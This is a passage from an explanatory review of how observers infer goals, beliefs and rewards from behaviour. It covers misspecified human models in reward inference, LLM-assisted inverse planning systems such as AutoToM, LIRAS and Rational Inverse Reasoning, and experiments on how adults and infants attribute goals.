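Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the agent in the two rooms discounts by 0.9 per step and the observer assumes 0.89. The observer then regards shaping with γ = 0.89 as harmless and may return a reward function that includes it. Let Φ be 1,000 in the left room and 0 in the right. The shaping adds 1,000 to the reward for each step that starts in the left room and subtracts 0.89 × 1,000 = 890 for each step that ends there. With the correct factor of 0.9, it would have to subtract 900 to cancel out, so every step that ends in the left room earns an extra 10. That is more than the agent's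 real reward, which was 1 for being in the right room.

The observer makes this mistake only by choosing a reward function with values as large as 1,000 when much smaller values would fit the behaviour equally well. A prior that favours small rewards would avoid it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might weaken their results, but warn that the restriction must not exclude the true one. Their theorems show what an observer can't guarantee, but not how large the error usually is.

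### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a similar warning. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

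The construction relies on the record being finite. Suppose a person can set a slider anywhere between 0 and 1, and the only recorded choice is 0.37. The person follows the observer's model, except that under their true reward there is a tall, very thin spike of extra probability at exactly 0.37. The spike contains too little probability to change their behaviour much, but it makes 0.37 the most likely choice under a reward that the model would never infer from that choice. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, since the spikes have to match the actions that happened to be recorded.

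They then prove that if both the person and the model of the person satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model. Roughly, the condition means that changing a reward steadily in one direction never makes an action less attractive and then more attractive. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate won't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues admit that the condition can fail even in simple navigation problems.

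They also derive bounds for particular biases. If a person is more short-sighted than the observer thinks, the error in the model is at most proportional to the difference between the two discount factors. This bound can be very loose. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9, it would still hold if the person always took an action that the model gave a 3 per cent probability.

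This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about the discount factor because the two papers allow the observer different candidate rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that the correct model would identify a single reward, which rules out shaping. Skalse and Abate reject this assumption as false in most real cases. They also object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the plain distance between reward parameters. By that measure, a small reward is close to its opposite but far from a much larger copy of itself, even though the copy makes the same behaviour optimal.

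An observer has some reason to trust Hong and colleagues' result when learning one number about a person in a task that is otherwise well understood, but much less reason when trying to learn a person's values from scratch.

The experiments belong to the easier case. In some, simulated agents crossed a grid to reach a goal of unknown value while underestimating the risk of slipping or undervaluing later rewards. In others, the observer inferred where a pilot in the game Lunar Lander was trying to land. Ten people played a version of this game and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions. The closer the model was to the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred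 landing site. Real improvements to a model may not reduce the error as steadily, because researchers can't mix in the policy they are trying to discover.

Some tasks reveal a person's preferences even when the person decides suboptimally. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies one-off decisions between two options, where the observer wants to know how bad the person considers each kind of mistake. A doctor who treats patients whenever an illness is at least 30 per cent likely must think that missing the illness is about 2.3 times as bad as treating a healthy person. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously well, the doctor's decisions would fit almost any threshold, so the observer needs borderline cases to identify the right one. The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that exact preferences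 can sometimes be recovered even from suboptimal decisions.

### Learning the biases from data

An observer could try to learn an agent's biases instead of guessing them. Evans and colleagues do this in a limited way. They infer the discount rate along with the preferences, but they had to decide in advance that the agent might discount hyperbolically. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such decisions. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group proposed learning general biases from demonstrations on a range of similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

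Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives a reason to expect this difficulty, since a consistent bias and a consistent preference may predict the same choices in every task. To tell them apart, the observer must already know the preference in some cases, or assume some limit on what a bias can look like. In Evans and colleagues' first experiment, the two earlier walks to the café gave participants a reason to think that Alice wanted the café, so they could call it temptation when she stopped for a doughnut.

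## Can a program construct the agent model as well as fit it?

In every method so far, someone decided in advance what the agent might want, what it might believe and how the two lead to action. In the corridor example, the detour made little sense until the observer thought of an agent that checks whether shop B is open. The observer had to come up with that explanation before using Bayes' rule to weigh it against the others. For the food trucks, Baker and colleagues wrote the grid of desires, the grid of beliefs and the rules for what the student could see. Someone would have to write a new model to explain behaviour in a kitchen.

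The choice of model can be part of the inference. *Mental inference* (2020) treats working out what kind of mind an agent has as Bayesian inference over a space of models. In its experiment, people watched short animations and accurately judged within seconds which mental capacities an agent had. But the researchers still had to write the space of models. Some newer programs use a language model for more of this work. It can suggest a motive, such as checking a door, without a list of motives written for the task.

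### AutoToM

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, use a language model for almost every step of inverse planning. Their program takes a story and a question about what someone in it wants or believes, then works as follows:

1. The language model extracts what an observer could see at each step, such as actions and the state of the world.
2. It picks the variables that seem necessary for the question, for instance the person's belief but not their goal.
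3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, and the program discards the implausible ones.
4. It judges how likely each observation, belief and action is, given the variables it depends on. Bayes' rule combines these judgements into a probability for each answer.
5. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another variable. If that doesn't help enough, it brings in the previous step of the story and tries again.

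The program scores each model by

U = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables),

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty. H is 0 for a certain answer and 0.693 for an even split between two. The program stops going back through the story when U reaches −0.693. This is a lenient standard. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, a model passes once one answer has a probability of about 0.67.

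In one test story, Kavya, a florist, sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. The first model contains only her observation and her belief, and it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, for a score of −0.733. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal would be unlikely to use roses she thought were damaged, so the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97 and the score to −0.195. The inference is sound, but the first model failed to capture the story's explicit statement that Kavya didn't know about the monkey.

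The program searches a narrower range of models than the term "model discovery" suggests. At each step of the story, it chooses from 30 configurations, which differ in whether they include a goal, a belief, an observation, or beliefs about someone else's mind. It adds variables one at a time and never tries most of the combinations. The values of the variables are less restricted, because the language model can propose any goal or belief it can put into words.

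Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for AutoToM, which ran on GPT-4o, and for three language models that answered directly.

| Benchmark | AutoToM | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi: beliefs in short template stories | 88.3 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 78.0 |
| BigToM: beliefs and actions in everyday stories | 86.9 | 82.4 | 86.9 | 82.8 |
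| MMToM-QA: one person's beliefs and goals at home | 83.0 | 44.0 | 64.7 | 54.0 |
| MuMA-ToM: people who help or hinder each other | 81.4 | 63.6 | 70.0 | 82.6 |
| Hi-ToM: beliefs about other people's beliefs | 72.5 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Average | 82.4 | 63.4 | 73.9 | 74.2 |

AutoToM gains 19 points over GPT-4o, and this is the cleanest comparison because both columns use the same language model. Its lead over the two reasoning models varies more between benchmarks. About 70 per cent of its advantage over Gemini comes from MMToM-QA, which is also the benchmark most relevant to goal inference. On that benchmark's two-choice questions about goals, AutoToM scored 69 per cent, while o3-mini scored 41 and GPT-4o 32, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Two earlier programs that combine a language model with a hand-written agent model scored 48 and 51. The GPT-4o version dates from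 August 2024 and the other two models from January 2025, so these figures don't show whether AutoToM would still beat a late-2026 model that answers directly.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off parts of the program and found that accuracy fell when it could not choose the structure to suit the question. When it used a POMDP for every question, the average fell from 82.4 to 72.6, mostly because accuracy on MuMA-ToM dropped to 51. When it could not add variables, the average fell to 77.5.

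Using every step of the story also lowered the average to 77.9 and nearly doubled the text the language model had to process. Extra evidence should not make a correct Bayesian calculation less accurate on average. The drop probably comes from errors in the language model's judgements, which build up as the program multiplies more of them together.

In another test, a simulated helper watched another agent do housework and joined in once it had some idea of the goal. Across 20 tasks, the pair finished 27.7 per cent faster than the agent did alone when AutoToM inferred the goal. When GPT-4o proposed goals directly, the gain was 6.8 per cent, hardly more than the 6.3 per cent from picking goals at random. This result is more persuasive than the multiple-choice scores because the helper had to act on its uncertainty.

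### Writing the world as a planning problem

AutoToM has no planner and relies on a language model to predict what people would do. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write down the problem and a planner to solve it. Their program, LIRAS, takes written instructions and a series of images. A language model that can also process images first writes an environment model in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, listing the kinds of object, the possible actions and what each action changes. It then writes an agent model, which covers the goals, beliefs and costs the agent might have and what the agent can see. Finally, it translates the images into PDDL, one grid cell at a time.

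The rest is ordinary inverse planning. An extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search, an algorithm by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, estimates the value of each action and infers the agent's goals, beliefs, rewards and costs, assuming the agent is Boltzmann-rational.

Ying and colleagues compared LIRAS's answers with average human judgements on the food trucks, on a task in which an astronaut crosses different terrains to collect packages, and on mazes with keys and gems. The table gives the correlations for some of these tests. The third column shows the results when the language model had the finished environment and agent models but not the inference engine.

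| Judgement | LIRAS | No inference engine | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Gems: each key works once | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Gems: keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

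LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model from early 2025. The third column shows that Gemini could describe the food-truck problem well enough for a planner to solve it, but couldn't work out the answer from its own description. The stronger o3, also from 2025, had a slightly higher correlation than LIRAS in three of the nine tests, including two maze tests that the table leaves out.

The mazes show why a written environment model is useful. In one maze, the agent walks towards a blue key at the top right. If each key works only once, gem B is the most likely goal, since an agent that wanted another gem would have fetched a closer key. If keys are reusable, the same key also opens the way to gem A. People who had read that keys were reusable rated A and B about equally likely. LIRAS did too, because changing one line in its environment model changed every plan. The language models that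 answered directly still chose B.

LIRAS relies on more human input than its name implies. The researchers specified the grid size and available actions, and the prompt included a tutorial and a worked example. The program discards any model that fails to run and samples again. This catches syntax errors, but a model that runs but has the wrong rules would still pass.

### Intentions as programs

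*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies inverse planning to robots that learn a task from one to three demonstrations. Each hypothesis is a short Python program that takes a description of a scene and returns goals, their order and constraints on how to achieve them. A program for "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order" would find the utensils in any kitchen, sort them and pass the result to the robot's planner. The robot can therefore use a correctly inferred program in a scene that looks nothing like the demonstration.

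A language model that processes images proposes a set of programs, and a planner scores them. The score assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational twice over, first in choosing a plan and then in carrying it out. To compare plans, the method samples many ways of executing each one and computes

F = −(1/β) log [average of exp(−β × cost)],

where failed attempts count as zero in the average. A plan is more probable if F is low. Suppose β = 1, and one plan succeeds in one attempt out of ten at a cost of 1, while another always succeeds at a cost of 2. F is 3.3 for the first and 2 for the second, so the demonstrator chooses the second with probability 0.79. If only the cheapest execution counted, the first would be the favourite, at 0.73. The formula thus expects people to prefer plans that are hard to get wrong.

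The method also rewards programs that explain details of the demonstration. If someone sets a mug down on a coaster and keeps it upright throughout, "put the mug on the coaster" fits, but most ways of doing that would tilt the mug at some point. A program that also requires the mug to stay upright makes the demonstration less of a coincidence, so it scores higher. After each round, the language model receives the scores and the reasons for them, and proposes better programs.

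Zandonati and colleagues first tested this on 35 tasks with coloured shapes on a flat surface. For tasks about where to move objects and in what order, the inferred program led to success in new scenes 30 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 59 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, the same language model succeeded 19 and 22 per cent of the time. On a harder set that included conditions and counting, the success rate after three demonstrations was 24 per cent with the scores and 14 per cent without. Extra demonstrations helped far more when the planner's scores were used to check each program against them.

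They then tested the method on a real robot arm with four long tidying and sorting tasks. In the 2026 revision of the paper, it recovered the right intention in three of the four tasks, and the robot behaved correctly in 42 per cent of new scenes after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, the language model never recovered the intention, and success after three demonstrations fell to 10 per cent. Four tasks are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the gap is large.

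The paper also reports that the method, with five guesses, matches people with one guess each on the tasks with shapes. This shows that the right program is often among the method's candidates, but not that the method understands demonstrations as well as people do.

### Fixing the structure and learning the rest

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) instead fix the structure by hand and train a neural network to learn the links. Their simulated pedestrians choose among 24 places and may wrongly believe that some are closed. The network is trained on 2,040 walks labelled with each pedestrian's actual preferences and beliefs. It then predicts the destination from the walk so far and its own estimates of those preferences and beliefs. An observer can edit an estimate, for example by marking a café as closed, and see how the prediction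 changes.

Halfway through a walk, the network identified the right destination 36 per cent of the time and an inverse planner 35 per cent. By the end of the walk, the inverse planner was right 93 per cent of the time and the network 56 per cent. The inverse planner had an accurate model of how the pedestrians move, which the network had to learn. An accurate hand-written model is hard to outperform, and automated construction is most useful where nobody has one.

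Doering and colleagues also trained a version of the network that left out the agent's beliefs, and it predicted destinations about as well as the full version. A program can therefore predict goals well even if its account of the agent's beliefs is poor or missing.

### What kind of search is this?

AutoToM, LIRAS and Rational Inverse Reasoning all search for models, but none of them selects a model by whether it makes the behaviour optimal, as a rationalising search does. AutoToM selects the model that gives the most confident answer for its size. LIRAS takes the first model that runs, so it never compares two models of the same scene. Rational Inverse Reasoning ranks programs by an approximate likelihood, which makes it the closest of the three to ordinary inverse planning with an open-ended list of goals.

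These programs all assume that the agent is rational rather than discovering it. LIRAS and Rational Inverse Reasoning build the assumption into the planner, while AutoToM takes it from the language model's expectations about people and, in some tests, from an explicit instruction. If the agent has a bias that the planner lacks, these programs can account for it only by inventing a goal or belief, as a hand-written model would.

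Rational Inverse Reasoning does have one strict test, which rejects any program whose goals and constraints the demonstration failed to meet. If a demonstrator dropped the last spoon on the floor, the test would reject the program that described what they intended. Sequential Inverse Plan Search, by contrast, could infer which gem an agent wanted even after the agent had made that gem impossible to reach.

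### When a confident model fits badly

AutoToM's preference for confident answers is risky, because a model that explains the behaviour badly can still give a confident answer. Suppose a question has two answers, equally likely at first. Model A gives the observed action a probability of 0.6 under the first answer and 0.4 under the second. Model B gives it 0.095 and 0.005. After the action, the first answer has a probability of 0.95 under model B but only 0.6 under model A, so AutoToM would choose model B unless it had many more variables. But the action's average probability is 0.5 under model A and only 0.05 under model B, so the evidence favours model A by ten to one. Baker and colleagues used this kind of average to choose between models with fixed goals, changing goals and subgoals.

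Rational Inverse Reasoning avoids this problem, but because it rewards specific explanations, it can favour programs that treat accidental details as part of the goal. Suppose the handle of the mug happened to end up pointing north. A program that requires it to point within 5 degrees of north rules out 35 of every 36 placements, so it makes the demonstration about 36 times as probable. This is a mild version of a contrived goal. Further demonstrations would expose it, unless the handle pointed north each time. With only one demonstration, the method relies on the language model being unlikely to propose such a program, and on an optional penalty for long programs.

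### Probabilities from a language model

AutoToM estimates the probability of an action, for use in Bayes' rule, by prompting a language model about whether the action is likely given a goal and a belief. One of its prompts adds, "If it's not certain but it's possible, it's likely." The resulting numbers are not quite likelihoods, because true likelihoods have to add up to 1 over all the actions the person could have taken. A vague goal, which allows many actions, must therefore give each of them a low probability. If someone picks the only apple from a bowl of ten different fruits, that choice should be about ten times as likely under "wants an apple" as under "wants some fruit". A language model that follows the prompt would rate the choice as likely in both cases.

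AutoToM's probabilities can be far from a sensible degree of belief, as another test story shows. Mark is looking for salmon. He has opened the stove and four cupboards and is about to open the microwave. AutoToM gives a probability of 0.998 that he thinks the salmon is in the microwave. This is the correct choice of the two offered, but someone who has already looked in five other places probably thinks only that the salmon might be there.

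Zhang and colleagues compared AutoToM's probabilities with human judgements, using written descriptions of a few of Baker and colleagues' scenes. The correlation was 0.93 for goals in the mazes, and 0.88 for desires and 0.73 for beliefs in the food-truck scenes. The food-truck correlations were much higher than those for the language models alone. But a correlation shows only that two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so answers that ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 could correlate perfectly with judgements that ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

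### Tests that share the method's assumptions

Some of the benchmarks follow the same conventions as the programs they test. In one story, a chef called Kofi adds peanut butter to a soup, an apprentice replaces it with tomato paste, and Kofi goes on cooking. The expected answer is that Kofi still believes the soup contains peanut butter, although nothing in the story indicates whether he noticed the change, and a real chef might well have. One of AutoToM's prompts includes the same convention, as an instruction to the language model not to assume that someone noticed a change unless this is clear from the story, but AutoToM still got the question wrong until a user corrected it. Other prompts describe how people behave when they want to help or hinder someone, which is the subject of MuMA-ToM. Researchers therefore still write part of the agent model, but in prompts instead of equations.

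The tests of LIRAS have a similar limitation. Ying and colleagues chose the food trucks and the astronaut because hand-written inverse planning models already fitted human judgements there. These are fair tests of whether a program can rebuild a model known to work, but that is easier than finding a model for a situation nobody has analysed. For the tasks with coloured shapes, Zandonati and colleagues defined every true intention as a program of the kind their method searches for. Success on those tasks doesn't show how the method would handle an intention that such programs can't easily express, such as making a table look welcoming.

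## Which account fits how people explain one another?

Baker and colleagues designed their maze and food-truck models to explain how people judge one another, so the main test is whether the models' probabilities match people's ratings. A good match shows that people reach roughly the same conclusions as an inverse planner, but not that they reason the same way, since a rationalising search or a rule of thumb often leads to the same answer.

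### Judging goals in mazes

In the 2009 experiments by Baker and colleagues, participants watched a dot move around a maze and read that it was a member of an intelligent alien species. In the first experiment, letters marked three possible goals, and a wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. The animation paused partway through, and 16 people rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

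The table gives the correlation between each model and the average ratings. The last row is for the rule of thumb that an alien wants whatever it last moved towards.

| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

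The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because their predictions were similar on most trials. The informative trials were those in which the alien walked around the wall despite a gap in it, then took a step that suited goals A and B equally well. Under the rule, A and B were about equally likely, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The rule uses only the alien's latest movement, so it can't take account of a route the alien didn't take.

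The best value of β ranged from 0.5 to 5, and no single model was best throughout. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this is a puzzle, since a full account would have to explain when people think of a goal as changing and when they look for a subgoal. The instructions also told participants that the dot was an agent, and in the first two experiments the letters gave them the list of goals. The results are therefore good evidence about how people weigh candidate goals, but not about how they come up with them.

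### Judging desires and beliefs

In the 2017 food-truck experiments by Baker and colleagues, people had to infer beliefs as well as preferences. In the first, 16 people watched a student walk around campus, then rated how much he liked each truck and what he had originally expected to find in the parking spot he couldn't see.

The second experiment reversed the problem. The 176 participants knew that a man preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, but they couldn't see where the three carts were or whether the Afghani and Burmese carts were open. In one scenario, the man sees the cart to the north, walks on until he can see the one to the west, then returns to the north to eat. Most participants concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. This arrangement would explain the man's path if he found the Afghani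 cart shut.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion-cue model predicts ratings without a planner, from whether the agent moved towards or away from each truck, using weights fitted to the participants' answers. It matched belief ratings as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone are not evidence that people invert a planner. But it did worse on desires and hidden carts, and it needed 10 weights for the first experiment and a new set of 48 for the second, while the full model used the same principles in both.

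The full model fitted people's belief ratings less well than their desire ratings. Belief ratings varied more with small changes in the layout of the scene, and the model captured only part of this variation. The 0.91 correlation for desires comes mostly from predicting differences between seven types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with desire ratings (0.07), compared with 0.28 for beliefs. Desire ratings hardly varied within a type, so there was little left to predict.

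### What infants expect

Infants can't give ratings, so psychologists measure how long they look at events, assuming they look longer at unexpected ones. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used this method in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* and concluded that one-year-olds can judge whether an action is a rational way to reach a goal.

*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reviews this experiment and those that followed. Infants repeatedly watched a ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the ball kept jumping than when it took the new, straight path. If they had preferred novelty, they would have looked longer at the straight path. In a control condition, the obstacle stood behind the ball from the start, so the jump was never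 necessary, and infants showed no sign of expecting the straight path.

Infants also seem to consider efficiency when they imitate people. In a study that Csibra describes, 14-month-olds saw a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most of the infants later used their heads too. When she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders, a minority did, perhaps realising that she had used her head only because her hands were busy.

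Csibra, Bíró and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, tested whether infants can infer something they haven't seen. In one experiment, a large ball followed a small one but had to go around a barrier because the gap was too narrow for it to fit through. The infants never saw the large ball catch the small one. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. When the small ball stopped, they looked longer if the large one went past it. Both results suggest that the infants saw the large ball as chasing the small one.

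In the other experiment, a ball jumped while a screen hid the space beneath it. When the screen was removed, 12-month-olds looked longer at an empty space than at an obstacle, as if they had assumed the ball had something to jump over. Nine-month-olds failed both tests.

Csibra proposes that infants connect an action, a goal and the physical constraints, and accept the combination only if the action is an efficient way to reach the goal under those constraints. If one of the three is missing, they infer one that makes the action efficient. This closely resembles a rationalising search. Infants predict the action when they can see the goal and the constraints. If the constraints are hidden, they look for an environment in which the action would be optimal, as McGregor and colleagues do for abstract systems, but consider only ordinary things such as obstacles.

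A likelihood model predicts the same result if it includes the possibility of a hidden obstacle. Suppose the infant initially thinks an obstacle is 50 per cent likely. The ball has to jump if there is an obstacle, but if there isn't, jumping has a utility 2 lower than going straight, so a Boltzmann-rational ball with β = 1 would jump with probability 0.12. After one jump, the probability of an obstacle is 1 / (1 + 0.12) = 0.89, and after three it is 0.998. Infants in these experiments see the jump many times, so by the end the two accounts make practically indistinguishable predictions.

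### Replications and simpler explanations

In *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, Wagner and Carey replicated the finding about the unseen goal of the chase, though this doesn't bear directly on the hidden obstacle. *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions* extends the principle to two shapes that work together to move a ball through a gap in a wall. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues report that 11-month-olds expect agents to direct their actions towards objects, which agrees with earlier studies of how infants interpret a hand reaching for a toy.

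Psychologists disagree about how general this early ability is. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* (Király, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2003) describes a "narrow scope" view that infants of six and nine months attribute goals only to very familiar actions such as grasping. The jumping balls count against this view, since nine-month-olds have presumably seen few balls jump over obstacles. Another theory is that infants attribute goals to anything that moves by itself. Csibra reports that self-propelled motion makes infants more likely to attribute a goal, but that they still attribute one without it if the movement looks efficient.

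Infants may reason about goals without reasoning about minds. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, propose that one-year-olds take a "teleological stance", in which they relate actions to goals and obstacles in the world without attributing desires or beliefs to the agent. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) contrasts a teleological answer to why the chicken crossed the road, "To get to the other side", with a mentalistic one, "It wanted to be on the other side."

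The two answers lead to the same predictions as long as the chicken can see everything relevant, so experimenters need an agent with a false belief to tell them apart. In an online experiment in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, infants watched rabbits look for a toy. When the rabbits knew that the toy had moved, infants looked more at the rabbit that opened the new box. When the rabbits wrongly believed it was still in the old box, infants looked more at the one that opened the old box. The preferences were slight, at 58 and 57 per cent, but the difference between the conditions was clear. This suggests that infants can take beliefs into account in some settings, but it doesn't show that they do so when they watch a ball jump.

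The distinction matters less when choosing between a search and inverse planning, because either method can be used with or without attributing beliefs to the agent. The model in the 2009 maze experiments assumes that the agent's beliefs match the maze, so it is a probabilistic version of the teleological stance.

### Do people really invert a planner?

The strongest reason to doubt that people carry out full inverse planning is that it takes a lot of computation, because the observer has to solve a hard planning problem for every combination of goal and belief. Baker and colleagues answer that their theory describes which inferences people make, not how they make them. People might, for example, guess the student's desires first and then use them to work out his beliefs. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a trained neural network could produce quick approximate answers, so people could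 have a model of rational agents and still use a shortcut.

But some shortcuts give different answers from full inverse planning. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, propose that people favour goals whose plans are easy to predict from what the agent has done so far. A full inverse planner considers every plan for each goal, including better ones that the agent passed up, whereas people may look mainly at how the agent could finish from where it is.

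Suppose an agent can make one toy by collecting a square and then a triangle, or another by collecting a square and then a circle. It walks four steps left to fetch a square. The nearest triangle is now one step further on, and the only circle is six steps further on. But there was also a square one step to the right of where the agent started, with a triangle one step beyond that. An agent that wanted the first toy could have finished in two steps by going right, whereas going left takes five. For the second toy, going left was the best choice. Full inverse planning therefore favours the second toy, while someone who looks only at the remaining steps would probably guess the first.

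Nakahashi and Yamada gave 47 people nine puzzles of this kind. The average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the predictability model and 0.77 with full inverse planning. The full model did worse when the agent still had several parts to collect, and so had many possible plans, but the predictability model did not.

This is good evidence that people don't consider every plan, but it doesn't show how often that matters. Nakahashi and Yamada used only nine puzzles, which they designed so that the two models would disagree. The full model fit some participants better, which suggests that people differ in how many alternatives they consider. The shortcut needs less computation, but it still assumes that the agent has a goal and prefers shorter routes, so it is more a version of inverse planning than an alternative to it.

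### Inferring relationships

Many everyday actions involve more than one person. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) study what people infer when, for example, two people bite from the same burrito. Their model treats the pair as one agent and adds a social cost to the physical effort of an action:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ.

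Risk measures how much the action exposes the two people to each other, and intimacy runs from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, an action with a risk of 10 carries a penalty of 1 for a close couple (intimacy 0.9) and 9 for two colleagues (intimacy 0.1). A language model lists what else the pair could have done and rates each option. A probabilistic model then infers what they want, how much effort the alternatives would have taken and how close they are.

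Chen and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 1,554 people. Participants took sharing a burrito as a sign of intimacy, but a weaker one if the pair were very hungry or would have had to go a long way for a knife. A model that used sharing as a direct cue to intimacy correctly predicted the direction in which opinions changed, but not the effect of hunger and distance. In the three pairs of experiments, the full model's correlations with people's changes of opinion were between 0.987 and 0.991. These correlations are based on averages over many people for 16 stories, and averaging removes most of the variation that a model might fail to predict. More impressively, a version fitted only to the stories about food had a correlation of 0.977 on stories about sharing other things, such as a bed or a secret.

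The results also suggest how people might avoid some of the computation that full inverse planning requires. Chen and colleagues argue that careful reasoning about other people is more plausible if it compares only a few relevant alternatives. Their model still needs a source for those alternatives, and they do not claim that people generate them as a language model does.

### Deciding when to watch

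People can also save effort by not thinking about someone else's goals. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) study when people consider such thinking worthwhile, using a game in which a player needs an amulet to reach a treasure chest but doesn't know which wizard has it. The player loses 3 points for each step, 5 for each visit to a wizard, and 1 for each step they watch another character take. That character may know where the amulet is, but may want a different chest and not need the amulet.

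Suppose there are two equally likely wizards, and trying the wrong one first would lose the player 17 points for four extra steps and an extra visit. Knowing the right wizard in advance then saves 8.5 points on average, so the player should watch for up to eight steps if that would reveal which wizard is right. Watching is worth less if the other character may be heading for a chest that needs no amulet. Ying and colleagues' model uses inverse planning to estimate what the player would learn by watching, and compares the expected gain with the points lost by waiting.

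In four experiments with 298 people after exclusions, the model's predictions matched how long people watched, with an overall agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Versions that left out either the other character's mind or what people gave up by watching scored at most 0.21. Ying and colleagues set the parameters in advance, so the match didn't come from fitting them to the results. People chose to watch a novice rather than an expert when the novice's next move would reveal more.

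Players watched more than the model predicted, perhaps because they were curious or unsure of their own judgement. The game rewarded them for thinking about the other characters and let them take their time. The results show that people can weigh the value of inferring a goal, but they may rely on simpler cues when they glance at a stranger in the street.

### What would tell the accounts apart?

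Most of these experiments compare inverse planning with motion cues or weaker versions of itself, not with a rationalising search. The two methods favour the same goal when an action is efficient for that goal and wasteful for the others. They differ more clearly when an action makes no sense under any listed goal.

When none of the listed goals makes an action rational, inverse planning still divides its probability among them, as in the corridor. A search rejects them all, so the observer has to look for another goal or a hidden circumstance. The 12-month-olds who expected an obstacle behind the screen seem to have done something like this. Infants may also look for a social purpose. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* concerns actions that achieve little in themselves but can signal a bond when someone else copies them.

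None of this rules out inverse planning, because a likelihood model can include hidden obstacles, social motives or an agent that moves at random. A better test would vary how unlikely the missing explanation is. Suppose obstacles are rare, and the observer initially sees only a 1 per cent chance that one is behind the screen. With the same planner as before, one jump raises this to 8 per cent and three jumps raise it to 86 per cent. An exact search rules out an empty space after the first jump, however rare obstacles are. The amount of wasted effort should matter too. If jumping took only 0.5 more units of effort than going straight, one jump would raise an initial probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent instead of 89, but the search would give the same answer.

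The third maze experiment comes closest to this test. Participants became more confident of an unmarked subgoal as the detours got longer and as more paths passed through the same point, as a likelihood model predicts. However, the published comparison uses average ratings, which would also rise gradually if each person switched suddenly from one explanation to another, but at different times. Individual ratings after each path would show whether a person's confidence rises gradually or jumps.

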